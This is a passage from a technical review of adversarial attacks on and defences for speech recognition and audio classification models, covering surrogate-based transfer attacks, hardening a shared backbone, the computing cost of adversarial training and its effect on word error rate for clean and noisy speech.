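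Using an audiobook surrogate instead of the public original gains the attacker 19 points, more than the private data and the private weights combined. The researchers have published their code, the audiobooks are free, and a comparable training run takes less than a day on one graphics card. Anyone determined enough to write an attack could train such a surrogate, so I would treat 43.1% as the more realistic figure for TransferBreaker and 27.8% as the figure for an attacker who doesn't suspect a defence. Combining six checkpoints of a surrogate in one attack raised the WER by about another two points in Polish.

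The 27.8% could also be optimistic because of label leaking, in which the private model learns to infer the correct words from the perturbation. The public model never changes, and the search for δ_base starts from zero and uses the correct transcript, so each perturbation is a fixed function of the recording and its transcript. The test attacks also use the correct transcript, so they would supply the same information. Any such effect must be partial, because attacked speech still produces more errors than clean speech. An attack that only pushes the public model's features away from their clean values, as Olivier and Raj's did, needs no transcript, so using one would show whether label leaking affects the result.

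Transcripts fail in different ways depending on the type of model. Whisper's decoder continues from its own earlier output, so it can get stuck in a loop or produce text unrelated to the audio. In one case, the speaker said in Portuguese that the train had arrived ten minutes late, and Whisper produced a credit for volunteer subtitlers and thanked the viewer for watching, presumably because its training data included such captions. A reader could not tell from this transcript that anything was wrong with the recording. The CTC models instead break words into misspelled fragments, which at least look like errors. Both kinds of failure can raise WER above 100%.

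### Making one backbone robust for many tasks

Some developers freeze a pretrained network, or backbone, and train only a small classifier on top of it. Adversarial fine-tuning would update the backbone separately for every task, so they would lose the benefit of training only the classifier. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) instead make the backbone robust once, before anyone has chosen a task. Three of them also worked on TransferBreaker. Both papers are preprints from October 2026, too recent for an independent group to have repeated either set of experiments.

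The design follows from a short argument about linear classifiers. For each layer ℓ of the backbone, let q_ℓ be the layer's output averaged over all frames of the recording, after centring and rescaling. The classifier works on a mixture of the layers,

z = Σ α_ℓ q_ℓ

with weights α_ℓ that are never negative and add up to 1. Class k gets the score w_k · z + b_k. The distance from z to the decision boundary between the correct class y and another class j is

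m_j = [ (w_y − w_j) · z + b_y − b_j ] / ‖w_y − w_j‖₂

The margin m is the smallest of these distances. Now suppose an attack moves the features from z to z + r. Each m_j changes by (w_y − w_j) · r / ‖w_y − w_j‖₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change cannot be larger than the length of r. All the distances therefore stay positive, and the label stays correct, if

‖r‖₂ < m

For example, if the correct class scores 2 points higher than the only other class and ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ is 5, the margin is 2 / 5 = 0.4. A movement of 0.3 can reduce this lead by at most 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, so the label cannot change. A movement of 0.5 could reduce it by 2.5 points and change the label, but only if the movement is towards the boundary. A movement smaller than the margin is therefore sufficient for a correct label but not necessary.

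This leaves two ways to make a classifier more robust: reduce the movement or widen the margin. The classifier's margin is unknown until there is a task, but the movement can be limited in advance. Because z is a weighted average of the layers, it cannot move further than the layer that moves most:

‖r‖₂ ≤ max over ℓ of ‖Δq_ℓ‖₂

Here Δq_ℓ is the change in q_ℓ. The inequality holds for every possible mixture, so if every layer of the backbone changes little, the guarantee covers any task. If only the final layer changes little, the guarantee covers only tasks that use that layer alone.

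### The two training stages

In the first stage, the training program measures the movement of each layer, d_ℓ, as the mean squared change of its features over all frames, divided by the layer's usual activation size. It combines these values with a smooth version of the maximum:

S(d) = (1/β) · log[ (1/L) · Σ exp(β · d_ℓ) ]

L is the number of layers and β is 30. For three layers with movements of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.23, while S is 0.46. Training therefore concentrates on the least stable layer. The full objective is

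min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of S(d) + 0.2 · P(x) ]

P is the mean squared difference, over all layers, between the new backbone's clean features and the original's. Without it, the network could reduce the movement by shrinking all its activations. The perturbations come from ten-step PGD at 30 dB. The objective requires no labels, so Mousavi and colleagues could train on 100 hours of unlabelled Common Voice recordings.

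A developer then freezes the backbone and learns the layer weights and a linear classifier from clean, labelled recordings of the task. The second stage freezes the layer weights too and widens the margin by minimising

cross-entropy − 2 · m̃

where m̃ is a smooth version of the margin m. Cross-entropy alone controls the margin poorly. Doubling all the classifier's weights and offsets doubles every lead in score and lowers the loss for correctly classified clips, but it doesn't move the boundary at all. The margin is a distance, so rescaling has no effect on it. This stage uses no adversarial examples.

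### Robustness on four tasks

Mousavi and colleagues tested keyword spotting, intent classification (working out what a spoken command asks for), speaker identification and recognition of four emotions. All attacks were white-box at an SNR of 30 dB, with gradients computed through the whole system. They ran four attacks, each with 50 steps and two restarts, and counted a clip as robust only if the model still labelled it correctly under all four. The table gives the robust accuracy in percent for wav2vec 2.0 large.

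| Training | Keywords | Intent | Speaker | Emotion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5.5 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Final layer stabilised | 38.2 | 36.1 | 15.6 | 9.8 | 24.9 |
| All layers stabilised | 62.2 | 61.0 | 34.8 | 26.5 | 46.1 |
| All layers stabilised, margin widened | 67.4 | 66.7 | 37.7 | 29.6 | 50.4 |
| All layers stabilised, classifier adversarially trained | 71.8 | 69.0 | 39.8 | 31.8 | 53.1 |
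| Full adversarial training for each task | 82.9 | 77.5 | 53.0 | 38.7 | 63.0 |

The two-stage method achieves about four fifths of the improvement of full adversarial training, without updating the backbone for each task. Its average clean accuracy is also slightly higher, at 82.9% against 81.6%. This makes it a good choice for a developer with many small tasks, but full adversarial training is clearly better for a single task where attacks are a serious concern. On keywords, full adversarial training reduces the share of successful attacks from about 33% to 17%.

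HuBERT and WavLM gave similar results, with mean robust accuracies of 54.0% and 55.3% for the two-stage method, but there is no full adversarial training of these models for comparison. (Averaged over all three backbones, the improvement over no defence is also 50.4 points, which is easily confused with wav2vec 2.0's accuracy of 50.4%.)

Most of the benefit comes from stabilising all the layers. Stabilising only the last one gives about half the robust accuracy, as expected from the argument about mixtures. Focusing on the least stable layer instead of the average layer adds 4.5 points. The penalty that preserves clean features is essential, because stable features are useless if they no longer distinguish the classes. Without the penalty, feature movement fell by 93% instead of 82%, but mean robust accuracy was 30 points lower and clean accuracy nearly 19 points lower.

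These results fit the movement-margin argument, but the argument does not guarantee any individual label. The training objective limits movement to √(S + log(L)/β). With 24 layers and a β of 30, this limit is at least 0.33, even if S is zero. The second stage works on a far smaller scale. On wav2vec 2.0, the margin at the tenth percentile of clips was only 0.013 larger than in the undefended system. PGD also only approximates the worst perturbation. Mousavi and colleagues therefore use movement and margin as indicators and rely on attacks to measure robustness.

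The direction in which an attack moves the features also matters. On intent classification, 84.6% of labels stayed correct under an attack that pushed the features as far as possible, compared with 68.3% under one that pushed them toward the nearest decision boundary. The backbone was trained on the first kind of attack because there was no classifier to target. This probably explains part of the gap between its robustness and that of full adversarial training. Feature scattering has a similar weakness, since it also trained on attacks that did not target a particular error.

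A large pretrained backbone evidently isn't necessary for a robust keyword spotter. An 80,400-parameter model trained with VIC-KD, the distillation method for small keyword spotters, was 86% accurate on attacked commands at around 30 dB. Wav2vec 2.0 large, which has roughly 300 million parameters, was 82.9% accurate under attack after full adversarial training. The two could well be equally robust, because the attacks and budgets differ, and the L2 budget for wav2vec 2.0 lets the attacker concentrate noise where it does the most damage.

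The two-stage method also might not protect a speech recogniser. All four tasks assign one label to the whole recording, so the classifier can average over frames, but a recogniser needs the right output at nearly every point. A three-second clip has about 150 frames in wav2vec 2.0, so a mean squared movement of 0.01 would allow a squared movement of 1.5 in a single frame if the others stayed still. Limiting the average movement would therefore not prevent an attacker from changing one word. A version for transcription would probably have to limit the movement of the least stable frame as well as the least stable layer.

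## The computing cost of adversarial training on long audio

The search for perturbations takes most of the computing time in adversarial training, because every attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network. Each pass takes more computation when the recording is long.

### Counting the work in one update

An ordinary training update has a forward pass, which computes the output and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes two gradients at each layer. The backward pass sends the gradient with respect to the layer's input to the layer below, and the optimiser uses the gradient with respect to the layer's weights to update them. Computing each gradient takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass. If the forward pass takes 1 unit of computation, the backward pass therefore takes about 2 and the whole update about 3.

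An attack step takes only about 2 units of compute, because it changes the audio and doesn't need the weight gradients. In the standard adversarial fine-tuning of Nafez and colleagues, ten attack steps take 20 units, and training takes 3 units for the clean recording and 3 for the perturbed one. The total is 26 units, or 8.7 times the 3 units of an ordinary update. With K attack steps, the factor is (2K + 6)/3.

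| Attack steps | Units per update | Relative to an ordinary update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 26 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 106 | 35 |
| 500 | 1,006 | 335 |

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler rule, in which K-step training takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. This rule counts each attack step as a full update and leaves out the clean recordings. For seven steps it gives a factor of 8, while counting 2 units per attack step gives 5.7. In the paper's timings for an image classifier, adversarial training took 5,418 minutes and ordinary training took 780, a factor of 6.9, which falls between the two estimates. A program that computes the weight gradients during the attack and then discards them uses 3 units per step, so the difference may depend partly on the software.

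The table also shows why researchers use many more attack steps in testing than in training, and why they often test on few recordings. Joshi and colleagues checked their sample of 100 utterances against the full test set by running seven-step PGD on the undefended recogniser. At an ε of 0.01, the WER was almost the same (63.6% and 63.5%), but at 0.001 it was 25.9% on the sample and 22.4% on the full set.

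Adversarial training does not slow down the finished model, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. Joshi and colleagues' joint system is an exception, because its denoiser has to process every recording before transcription.

### Measured hours and memory

Nafez and colleagues timed three kinds of fine-tuning on about 30 hours of Polish speech. They used one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card (GPU) with 24 GB of memory, and trained in mixed precision, which does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. They used batches of four recordings for Whisper-medium and eight for wav2vec 2.0 large.

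| Model and training | Hours per epoch | Measured factor | Counted factor | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, ordinary | 0.42 | 1 | 1 | 17.2 GB |
| Whisper, standard adversarial | 2.91 | 6.9 | 8.7 | 18.9 GB |
| Whisper, TransferBreaker | 5.20 | 12.4 | 12.3 | 21.7 GB |
| wav2vec 2.0, ordinary | 0.14 | 1 | 1 | 18.1 GB |
| wav2vec 2.0, standard adversarial | 1.00 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 18.4 GB |
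| wav2vec 2.0, TransferBreaker | 1.80 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 19.3 GB |

Half of TransferBreaker's updates compute perturbations on the public model alone, which takes 20 units of computation. The other half need a gradient from both the public and the private model at every attack step, which takes 40 units, so the average is 30. Training on the clean and perturbed recordings adds 6 units, and computing the public model's features for the clean recording adds about 1. The total is about 37 units, or 12.3 times the computation of an ordinary update.

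The count is about a quarter too high for standard adversarial fine-tuning. Loading the audio, changing the weights and other work done once per update, regardless of the number of attack steps, lower the measured factor, but they should also lower it for TransferBreaker, where the count is almost exact. Each unit that TransferBreaker adds to standard fine-tuning took about twice as long as each unit that standard fine-tuning adds to ordinary training. Nafez and colleagues don't break the times down further, so the reason is unclear.

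Training Whisper-medium for the full four epochs on 30 hours of speech takes 1.7 hours with ordinary fine-tuning, 11.6 with standard adversarial fine-tuning and 20.8 with TransferBreaker. These times are manageable, but at the same rate a single epoch on 1,000 hours of speech would take 14 hours, four days and seven days respectively.

Adversarial training increases memory use much less than training time. The attack steps run in sequence, so the program can discard each step's intermediate results before starting the next. Between steps it only has to keep the perturbation and its momentum, which together take less than 4 MB for a 30-second recording. TransferBreaker also keeps the frozen public model in memory. For Whisper-medium, which has roughly 0.8 billion parameters, this takes 1.6 GB at two bytes per parameter or 3.2 GB at four. Measured memory use was 2.8 GB higher than in standard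 fine-tuning.

### What longer recordings add

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, while a 15-second utterance has 240,000 samples. Wav2vec 2.0 turns this utterance into about 750 frames, compared with 50 for a one-second keyword. Each attack step takes longer on the longer recording, but adversarial training multiplies the computation by about the same factor for both.

Attention compares each frame with every other frame. Our 15-second utterance has 562,500 such pairs and the keyword has 2,500, so 15 times the length means 225 times the pairs. However, attention is only part of the work in a Transformer layer. For T frames, each a vector of d numbers, comparing and combining the frames takes about 2T²d multiplications. The rest of the layer processes each frame separately and takes about 12Td². The ratio between the two is

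2T²d / 12Td² = T / 6d

In wav2vec 2.0 large, the model width d is 1,024, so at 750 frames, comparing every pair of frames adds only 12% to the rest of the computation. The two parts become equal at 6,144 frames, or about two minutes of audio. The quadratic growth in pairwise comparisons is therefore a serious problem for unsegmented lectures and phone calls, but not for the single sentences in most speech datasets.

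Whisper wastes computation on short recordings because it pads every input to 30 seconds, which its encoder represents as 1,500 frames. For a five-second sentence, five sixths of these frames contain only padding, and the encoder processes them again at every attack step. But a 25-second recording takes the encoder no more computation than a five-second one, and splitting longer audio into windows avoids the squared growth. In the Polish timings, Whisper-medium took three times as long per epoch as wav2vec 2.0, but it also has more than twice as many parameters, so the effect of the window alone is unknown.

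Recurrent layers, which the recogniser of Huq and colleagues uses, must process frames in order because each result depends on the previous one. The backward pass goes through the same frames in reverse order. For a recording of 750 frames, ten attack steps therefore require 15,000 sequential operations per recurrent layer, and a GPU with more processors cannot reduce that number. A Transformer encoder processes all frames of a recording at once. Whisper's decoder can also process the whole transcript at once during an attack, because it receives the correct earlier tokens when the loss is computed. But the attack steps must still run in order, since each one starts from the perturbation that the last one produced.

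Length also limits the batch size, because the program has to store intermediate results for every frame until the backward pass. A batch of four or eight recordings may not fully use a large GPU. If the recordings differ in length, padding wastes more computation. A batch with recordings of 3, 4, 5 and 15 seconds takes up 60 seconds after padding, of which only 27 are speech. Grouping recordings of similar length avoids most of this waste, and the benefit is larger in adversarial training because every attack step processes the padding again.

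Using more GPUs can shorten training time. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), an image study, one-step adversarial training took roughly twice as long as ordinary training on two GPUs but about the same time on eight. Seven-step training on eight GPUs took about twice as long as ordinary training. More GPUs don't reduce the total computation, though, so someone who rents them by the hour may save little money.

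### Fewer attack steps

The time an attack takes grows nearly in proportion to its number of steps. For one image classifier, *A2* (2022) reports 19.75 seconds for one step, 147.09 for ten and 287.76 for twenty, or about 14 seconds for each additional step. Nafez and colleagues train with ten steps instead of the 50 they use for testing. Training with 50 would take about four times as much computation per update.

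One-step training reduces the computation from 26 units to 8. Speech researchers have tested it more than any other shortcut, but it can leave a model with little protection against stronger attacks. Kürzinger and colleagues reduced the computation even further by adding adversarial examples with a probability of only 5%. An extra example takes 5 units for a simple one-step attack (2 to compute it and 3 to train on it), so on average this adds 0.25 units, or 8%, to an ordinary update. Their attack on the decoder takes somewhat more computation because it needs gradients for several windows of the transcript.

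In the best-known speedup, Wong and colleagues trained a robust CIFAR-10 image classifier in six minutes, compared with about 80 hours for the original PGD training. Most of the speedup came from a fast training recipe, which used mixed precision and a learning rate that rises and then falls, rather than from using fewer steps. With this recipe, seven-step PGD took only 69 minutes. One-step training took 12 minutes in the same experiments, with robust accuracy almost five points lower. Speech developers who already use mixed precision, as Nafez and colleagues do, already have part of the speedup from the recipe.

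### Reusing gradients and perturbations

The "free" training of Shafahi and colleagues removes the separate attack. Each backward pass computes the gradients for both the weights and the input, so the program updates the model and the perturbation at the same time. It trains on each batch m times in a row so that the perturbation gets several steps, and it divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total work constant.

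On CIFAR-10, free training with m = 8 took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training. It reached 46.3% robust accuracy and 86.0% clean accuracy, compared with 45.5% and 87.3% for seven-step PGD training. With m = 2, robust accuracy was only 33.4%.

No speech researcher seems to have published a test of free training, and the method is poorly suited to short fine-tuning. Nafez and colleagues fine-tune for four epochs. With m = 8, that would shrink to half an epoch, so the model would never see half of the recordings. Even m = 4 would allow only one pass through the data. Free training also starts each batch from the previous batch's perturbation, which won't fit if the new recordings have different lengths. Random starting points would easily solve this second problem, and Wong and colleagues found that they worked slightly better in one-step training.

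Another approach from image research, used in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), is to store the perturbation for each example and continue from it in the next epoch. Storage would not be an obstacle for speech, since perturbations for 30 hours of audio take up about 3.5 GB at two bytes per sample. But training for only four epochs could reuse each perturbation at most three times.

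*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes YOPO, which reduces the computation within a single attack. YOPO computes the gradient at the first layer's output, then reuses it for several updates to the input, each of which requires computation only in the first layer. YOPO may be less accurate for speech models whose later layers respond very differently after a small change, but no published work has tested this on speech.

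Joshi and colleagues trained their speech denoiser on stored perturbations because computing such long attacks during training could have taken months. But the denoiser became robust only when they trained it jointly with the recogniser, which required new attacks at every update.

One version of that joint training froze the recogniser and updated only the denoiser, but this saves little computation because the attack still has to pass through both networks. Ignoring the small denoiser, seven attack steps and one update on perturbed audio take 17 units of computation, and freezing the recogniser removes only the 1 unit for its weight gradients. A larger saving would require training for fewer epochs. Joshi and colleagues expected that fewer would be needed but did not measure this.

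The public model in TransferBreaker never changes, so a program could compute each recording's public-model perturbation once, store it, and reuse it in every epoch, provided that it doesn't alter the recording in between. Over four epochs, this would save about 14% of TransferBreaker's work by the count above, and 58% for the simpler variant that trains only on the public model's perturbations.

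### One perturbation source per batch

TransferBreaker chooses randomly between two kinds of perturbation at each update. Nafez and colleagues compared this with using both kinds at every update, on Whisper-medium in Polish. Using both increased training time from 20.8 to 40.5 hours, but reduced WER under attack from the public model only from 24.2% to 23.8%. Clean WER rose from 12.0% to 12.2%. The second perturbation is not worth almost 20 more hours here, although the comparison did not include the attack from a trained surrogate, for which the mixed perturbations matter most.

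### Hardening a backbone once

Developers who need several classifiers can do adversarial training once and reuse the result. Mousavi and colleagues make a pretrained backbone robust, then train a small classifier for each task. On an RTX 4090, the first stage took 18.9 GPU-hours (hours of work on one GPU) and the final stage took 0.37 per task, compared with 10.7 per task for full adversarial training. The final stage is fast because the program runs the frozen backbone on the recordings in advance and stores the results. It then trains only the classifier for 50 epochs, without attacks.

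For n tasks, the shared backbone costs 18.9 + 0.37n GPU-hours and full adversarial training costs 10.7n. The two are equal at

n = 18.9 / (10.7 − 0.37) ≈ 1.8

| Tasks | Shared backbone | Full adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 19.6 | 21.4 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 42.8 |
| 10 | 22.6 | 107.0 |

The shared backbone therefore uses less compute from the second task on, but its classifiers are less robust, with 50.4% accuracy under attack for wav2vec 2.0 compared with 63.0%. With two tasks, it saves less than two GPU-hours, which is a poor reason to accept the lower accuracy, but with ten it saves 84 GPU-hours, which makes the choice harder.

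The break-even point also depends on the tasks. Mousavi and colleagues don't separately report how long it takes to train the first version of each classifier on clean recordings. If it takes more than about 0.9 hours, the shared backbone saves computing time only from the third task on. If the tasks had so little data that full adversarial training took half as long, the shared backbone would need four tasks to save time.

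If a laboratory published a hardened backbone, other developers would avoid the 18.9 hours of hardening and would need less computing even for a single task. Publishing the weights would also give them to attackers, but the 50.4% figure is already for an attacker who has them.

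## The effect on word error rate for clean and noisy speech

In 2018, Sun and colleagues lowered their recogniser's average WER on Aurora-4 by 14% by adding FGSM examples to the training data, but most later studies found that adversarial training raised WER on unattacked speech. The results differ mainly because the studies used different kinds of test recordings. Later studies mostly used audiobooks or read sentences without added noise, and the 2018 recogniser also got worse on Aurora-4's clean set. About 92% of the improvement in its average came from set D, which combines noise with channel distortion and on which the baseline's WER was 18%.

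### Clean WER across studies

The table compares adversarially trained recognisers with the ordinary one from the same study, on speech without an attack (WER in percent).

| Study and test speech | Adversarial training | Ordinary WER | WER after | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, Aurora-4 clean set | FGSM | 3.21 | 3.51 | +0.30 | +9% |
| Kürzinger and colleagues, TED-LIUM | Hybrid FGSM, smaller network | 18.6 | 16.5 | −2.1 | −11% |
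| Huq and colleagues, LibriSpeech | FGSM | 28.78 | 33.70 | +4.92 | +17% |
| | PGD | 28.78 | 33.16 | +4.38 | +15% |
| | Feature scattering | 28.78 | 30.01 | +1.23 | +4% |
| | mixPGD | 28.78 | 29.02 | +0.24 | +1% |
| Joshi and colleagues, LibriSpeech | Recogniser fine-tuned | 4.53 | 4.97 | +0.44 | +10% |
| | Joint, both updated | 4.53 | 5.17 | +0.64 | +14% |
| | Joint, only denoiser updated | 4.53 | 5.70 | +1.17 | +26% |
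| Nafez and colleagues, Common Voice, 12 settings | Standard fine-tuning | 16.4 | 20.3 | +3.9 | +24% |
| | TransferBreaker | 16.4 | 18.9 | +2.5 | +15% |

Word error rate falls in only one row of the table, and that result is weak evidence because the two networks differ in size. The 2019 Mandarin recogniser by Sun, Guo and colleagues is another exception, with a 16.7% lower character error rate on clean speech.

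The four rows for Huq and colleagues depend on a standard model whose WER looks too low for its character error rate. If the ratio between the two rates were the same as in the other four models, the standard model's WER would be about 35%, and every kind of adversarial training would have lowered the WER. However, the text of the paper also gives the standard WER as 28.75%, so if either figure is wrong, it is more likely the character error rate.

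The 1.17-point WER increase in Joshi and colleagues' joint system amounts to about 24 more errors in roughly 2,050 words. They froze the recogniser to protect its performance on ordinary speech, but WER rose less when they updated both networks. This may be because a frozen recogniser can't adapt to the denoiser's changes to clean audio. All the defended systems also add random noise, which by itself raised WER from 4.53% to 4.78%. Compared with that, adversarial fine-tuning of the recogniser alone added only 0.19 points, or about four errors.

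Before fine-tuning, the public pretrained models used by Nafez and colleagues had an average WER of 24.5% across the 12 settings. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by 8.1 points, TransferBreaker by 5.6 and standard adversarial fine-tuning by 4.2. A company that chooses standard adversarial fine-tuning therefore gives up about half the benefit of adapting the model to its language.

Some other defences increase clean WER more. On Whisper-medium in Polish, putting a diffusion model in front of the recogniser raised it from 9.6% to 23.1%, while TransferBreaker raised it to 12.0%. An ordinary denoiser raised it only to 10.9% but gave much less protection.

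### Why the changes differ so much

Sun and colleagues tried several values of the perturbation budget, ε, on development recordings and kept the one with the lowest WER. Heinrich and colleagues similarly chose theirs for bird sounds by checking performance on unperturbed recordings. A budget chosen this way is unlikely to hurt performance much, because the researchers would have rejected one that did. On CHiME-4, the gains were consistent only below an ε of 0.25. Researchers who study attacks instead choose ε to prepare for an attacker, even if clean WER rises.

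A suitable ε can lower WER because adversarial examples also act as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) penalised changes in a classifier's output probabilities when each input was shifted slightly in the direction that changed them most. This gave the best results at the time on two image datasets when only some of the images had labels. Dropout, another regulariser, worked less well on noisy speech, where Sun and colleagues got only very small gains from it.

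The size of ε only partly explains how much adversarial training raises WER. Huq and colleagues used an ε of only 0.00004, and FGSM training still raised WER by almost five points. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned their recogniser with values up to 500 times larger, and its WER rose by less than half a point.

The share of clean speech in training may matter too. Sun and colleagues' program alternates between clean and perturbed batches, while Kürzinger and colleagues' program adds perturbed copies with a probability of only 5%. Nafez and colleagues give clean recordings a fifth of the weight in the transcription loss, and the mixPGD algorithm, as printed, leaves them out of the weight update. Joshi and colleagues' formula also leaves them out, but their recogniser had already learned from 960 hours of clean speech and continued training at a tenth of its original learning rate. More than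 40% of its training perturbations were also probably inaudible, with an ε below 0.001. Of these researchers, only Nafez and colleagues varied the share of clean speech while keeping the other settings the same. They did this by changing the weight on attacked speech, and found that WER on clean speech rose as the clean share fell.

A given increase in WER is larger in relative terms when the baseline WER is low. Standard adversarial fine-tuning raised average WER by 3.3 points in Polish, from 10.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, and by 4.7 points in Arabic, from 24.3%. The relative increase was therefore about a third in Polish and a fifth in Arabic.

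### The weight on attacked speech and the number of epochs

Nafez and colleagues trained TransferBreaker with three weights on the loss for attacked speech. The table gives the WER in percent for Polish, with attacks computed on the public model. A weight of zero means ordinary fine-tuning, which also lacks TransferBreaker's feature penalty.

| Weight | Whisper-medium, clean | Whisper-medium, attacked | wav2vec 2.0, clean | wav2vec 2.0, attacked |
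|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 86.7 | 12.2 | 86.2 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 25.9 | 16.1 | 25.6 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 24.2 | 16.8 | 24.8 |
| 6 | 13.2 | 24.8 | 17.4 | 24.9 |

A weight of 6 is worse than 4 in every column. The choice between 2 and 4 depends on how often attacks occur. For Whisper, raising the weight from 2 to 4 adds 0.5 points on clean speech and removes 1.7 on attacked speech. If attackers perturb a share p of the recordings, the higher weight gives a lower average WER when

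1.7p > 0.5(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 23%. For wav2vec 2.0 the threshold is 47%. Few services face attacks on that scale, so a weight of 2 seems the better default, although Nafez and colleagues chose 4. By the same calculation, TransferBreaker with a weight of 2 beats ordinary fine-tuning once attackers perturb about 3% of recordings for Whisper or 6% for wav2vec 2.0. (All of these thresholds come from single training runs, and a difference of half a point could easily change in another run.)

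The feature penalty lowered Whisper's WER on clean speech from 12.8% to 12.0% but raised wav2vec 2.0's from 16.4% to 16.8%.

Doubling standard adversarial fine-tuning from four epochs to eight lowered WER slightly on both clean and attacked speech. Clean WER fell from 12.9% to 12.5% for Whisper and from 17.3% to 17.0% for wav2vec 2.0, while WER under attack fell by 2.5 and 2.3 points. Clean WER was still 2.9 and 4.8 points higher than after four epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, so too few epochs can explain only a small part of the increase. Eight epochs also take twice as much computation.

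### Babble noise and phone compression

Nafez and colleagues also tested TransferBreaker on two ordinary disturbances that it had not been trained on. One was babble, the sound of many people talking at once, at an SNR of 15 dB. The other was AMR-NB, a mobile phone speech codec, at 6.7 kilobits per second. The table gives the WER in percent on the Polish test set.

| Model | Training | Clean | Babble | Phone codec |
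|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | Ordinary | 9.6 | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| Whisper-medium | TransferBreaker | 12.0 | 13.2 | 15.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | Ordinary | 12.2 | 22.6 | 29.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | TransferBreaker | 16.8 | 20.7 | 25.1 |
| MMS-1B | Ordinary | 8.9 | 15.6 | 20.1 |
| MMS-1B | TransferBreaker | 10.7 | 14.1 | 17.2 |

The disturbances raised TransferBreaker's WER by less in all six comparisons, often by less than half as much. Its WER under disturbance was also lower in five of them. The exception was Whisper under babble, where the smaller increase didn't quite make up for a higher starting WER.

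As on Aurora-4 in 2018, accuracy fell on clean speech and rose on degraded speech. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the recordings. For MMS-1B, TransferBreaker has the lower average WER if more than 38% of recordings come through the phone codec and the rest are clean. For wav2vec 2.0, more than 71% would have to contain babble, with the rest clean. A call centre might therefore benefit even if nobody attacks it, while a dictation program in a quiet office would make more errors.

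However, this test has no random-noise control like the one on Aurora-4. Some of TransferBreaker's gain may come from training on any kind of noise, which ordinary augmentation provides with far less computation. The test also leaves out standard adversarial fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether that method, which has a higher clean WER, would bring a similar benefit.

### Explanations for the loss on clean speech

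One explanation is that adversarial training makes the model ignore faint acoustic cues. Suppose the "th" in "thin" is 25 dB quieter than the speech as a whole. A perturbation 22 dB quieter than the speech, the training budget of Nafez and colleagues, can then be 3 dB louder than the consonant and hide the difference between "thin" and "fin". To transcribe the perturbed word correctly, the model has to rely less on the consonant and more on the surrounding words. It may then fail to use the consonant in a clean recording, where it is audible.

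Training a model to resist perturbations in fewer directions apparently preserves more accuracy on clean speech. The best evidence on speech comes from experiments that varied which perturbations the model had to resist. In nine settings, average clean WER was 16.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 21.2% after standard adversarial fine-tuning, which tries to make the model insensitive in every direction. Computing the perturbations on the frozen public model instead, with the same budget and loss weight, gave a clean WER of 18.9%, and clean WER was lower than with the standard method in all nine settings. But these models were also easier to attack directly. Their white-box WER averaged 65.6% across four settings, compared with 57.6% for the standard method in the same settings.

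The smaller losses under phone compression also fit this explanation, since a model that depends less on fine detail is affected less when a codec removes it. A direct test would count how often the model confuses particular speech sounds before and after adversarial training. None of the studies in the clean WER table reports such counts.

Limited capacity could also be responsible. An adversarially trained network has to give the right output for a whole neighbourhood around each recording, which may require a more complicated function than a small network can represent. Averaged over three languages, standard adversarial fine-tuning raised clean WER as follows:

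| Model | Approximate parameters | Increase in clean WER |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 0.3 billion | 5.7 points |
| MMS-1B | 1 billion | 4.6 points |
| Whisper-medium | 0.8 billion | 3.4 points |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 0.8 billion | 1.8 points |

The smallest model lost the most, as this explanation predicts, but the largest lost the second most. The order fits the type of model better, since both CTC models lost more than both Whisper models. This may be because Whisper's decoder can use earlier words to replace an unclear sound. The models also differ in their pretraining, so a proper test of capacity would need several sizes of one model.

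Meta's experiments with a keyword spotter point to distorted batch-normalisation statistics as another cause. But Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 don't normalise across a batch, so this can't explain their losses in accuracy.

The results for small datasets so far don't support the other common explanation, which is too little data. With few recordings, a network may learn to resist perturbations of those recordings in ways that don't suit new speech. But with about two and a half hours of speech before augmentation, TransferBreaker raised Whisper-medium's clean WER by 11% in Finnish and 7% in Vietnamese. With about 30 hours, the increases were 25% in Polish, 21% in Portuguese and 6% in Arabic. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the languages differ and a smaller dataset also means fewer updates, which leave the model closer to the public original.

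Repeating Nafez and colleagues' 1,000-hour experiment in Polish with adversarial examples would test the explanation properly. Results from image classifiers are some reason for caution. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, Nafez and colleagues put the best robust models at 77.0% clean accuracy and the best standard ones at about 87.8%.
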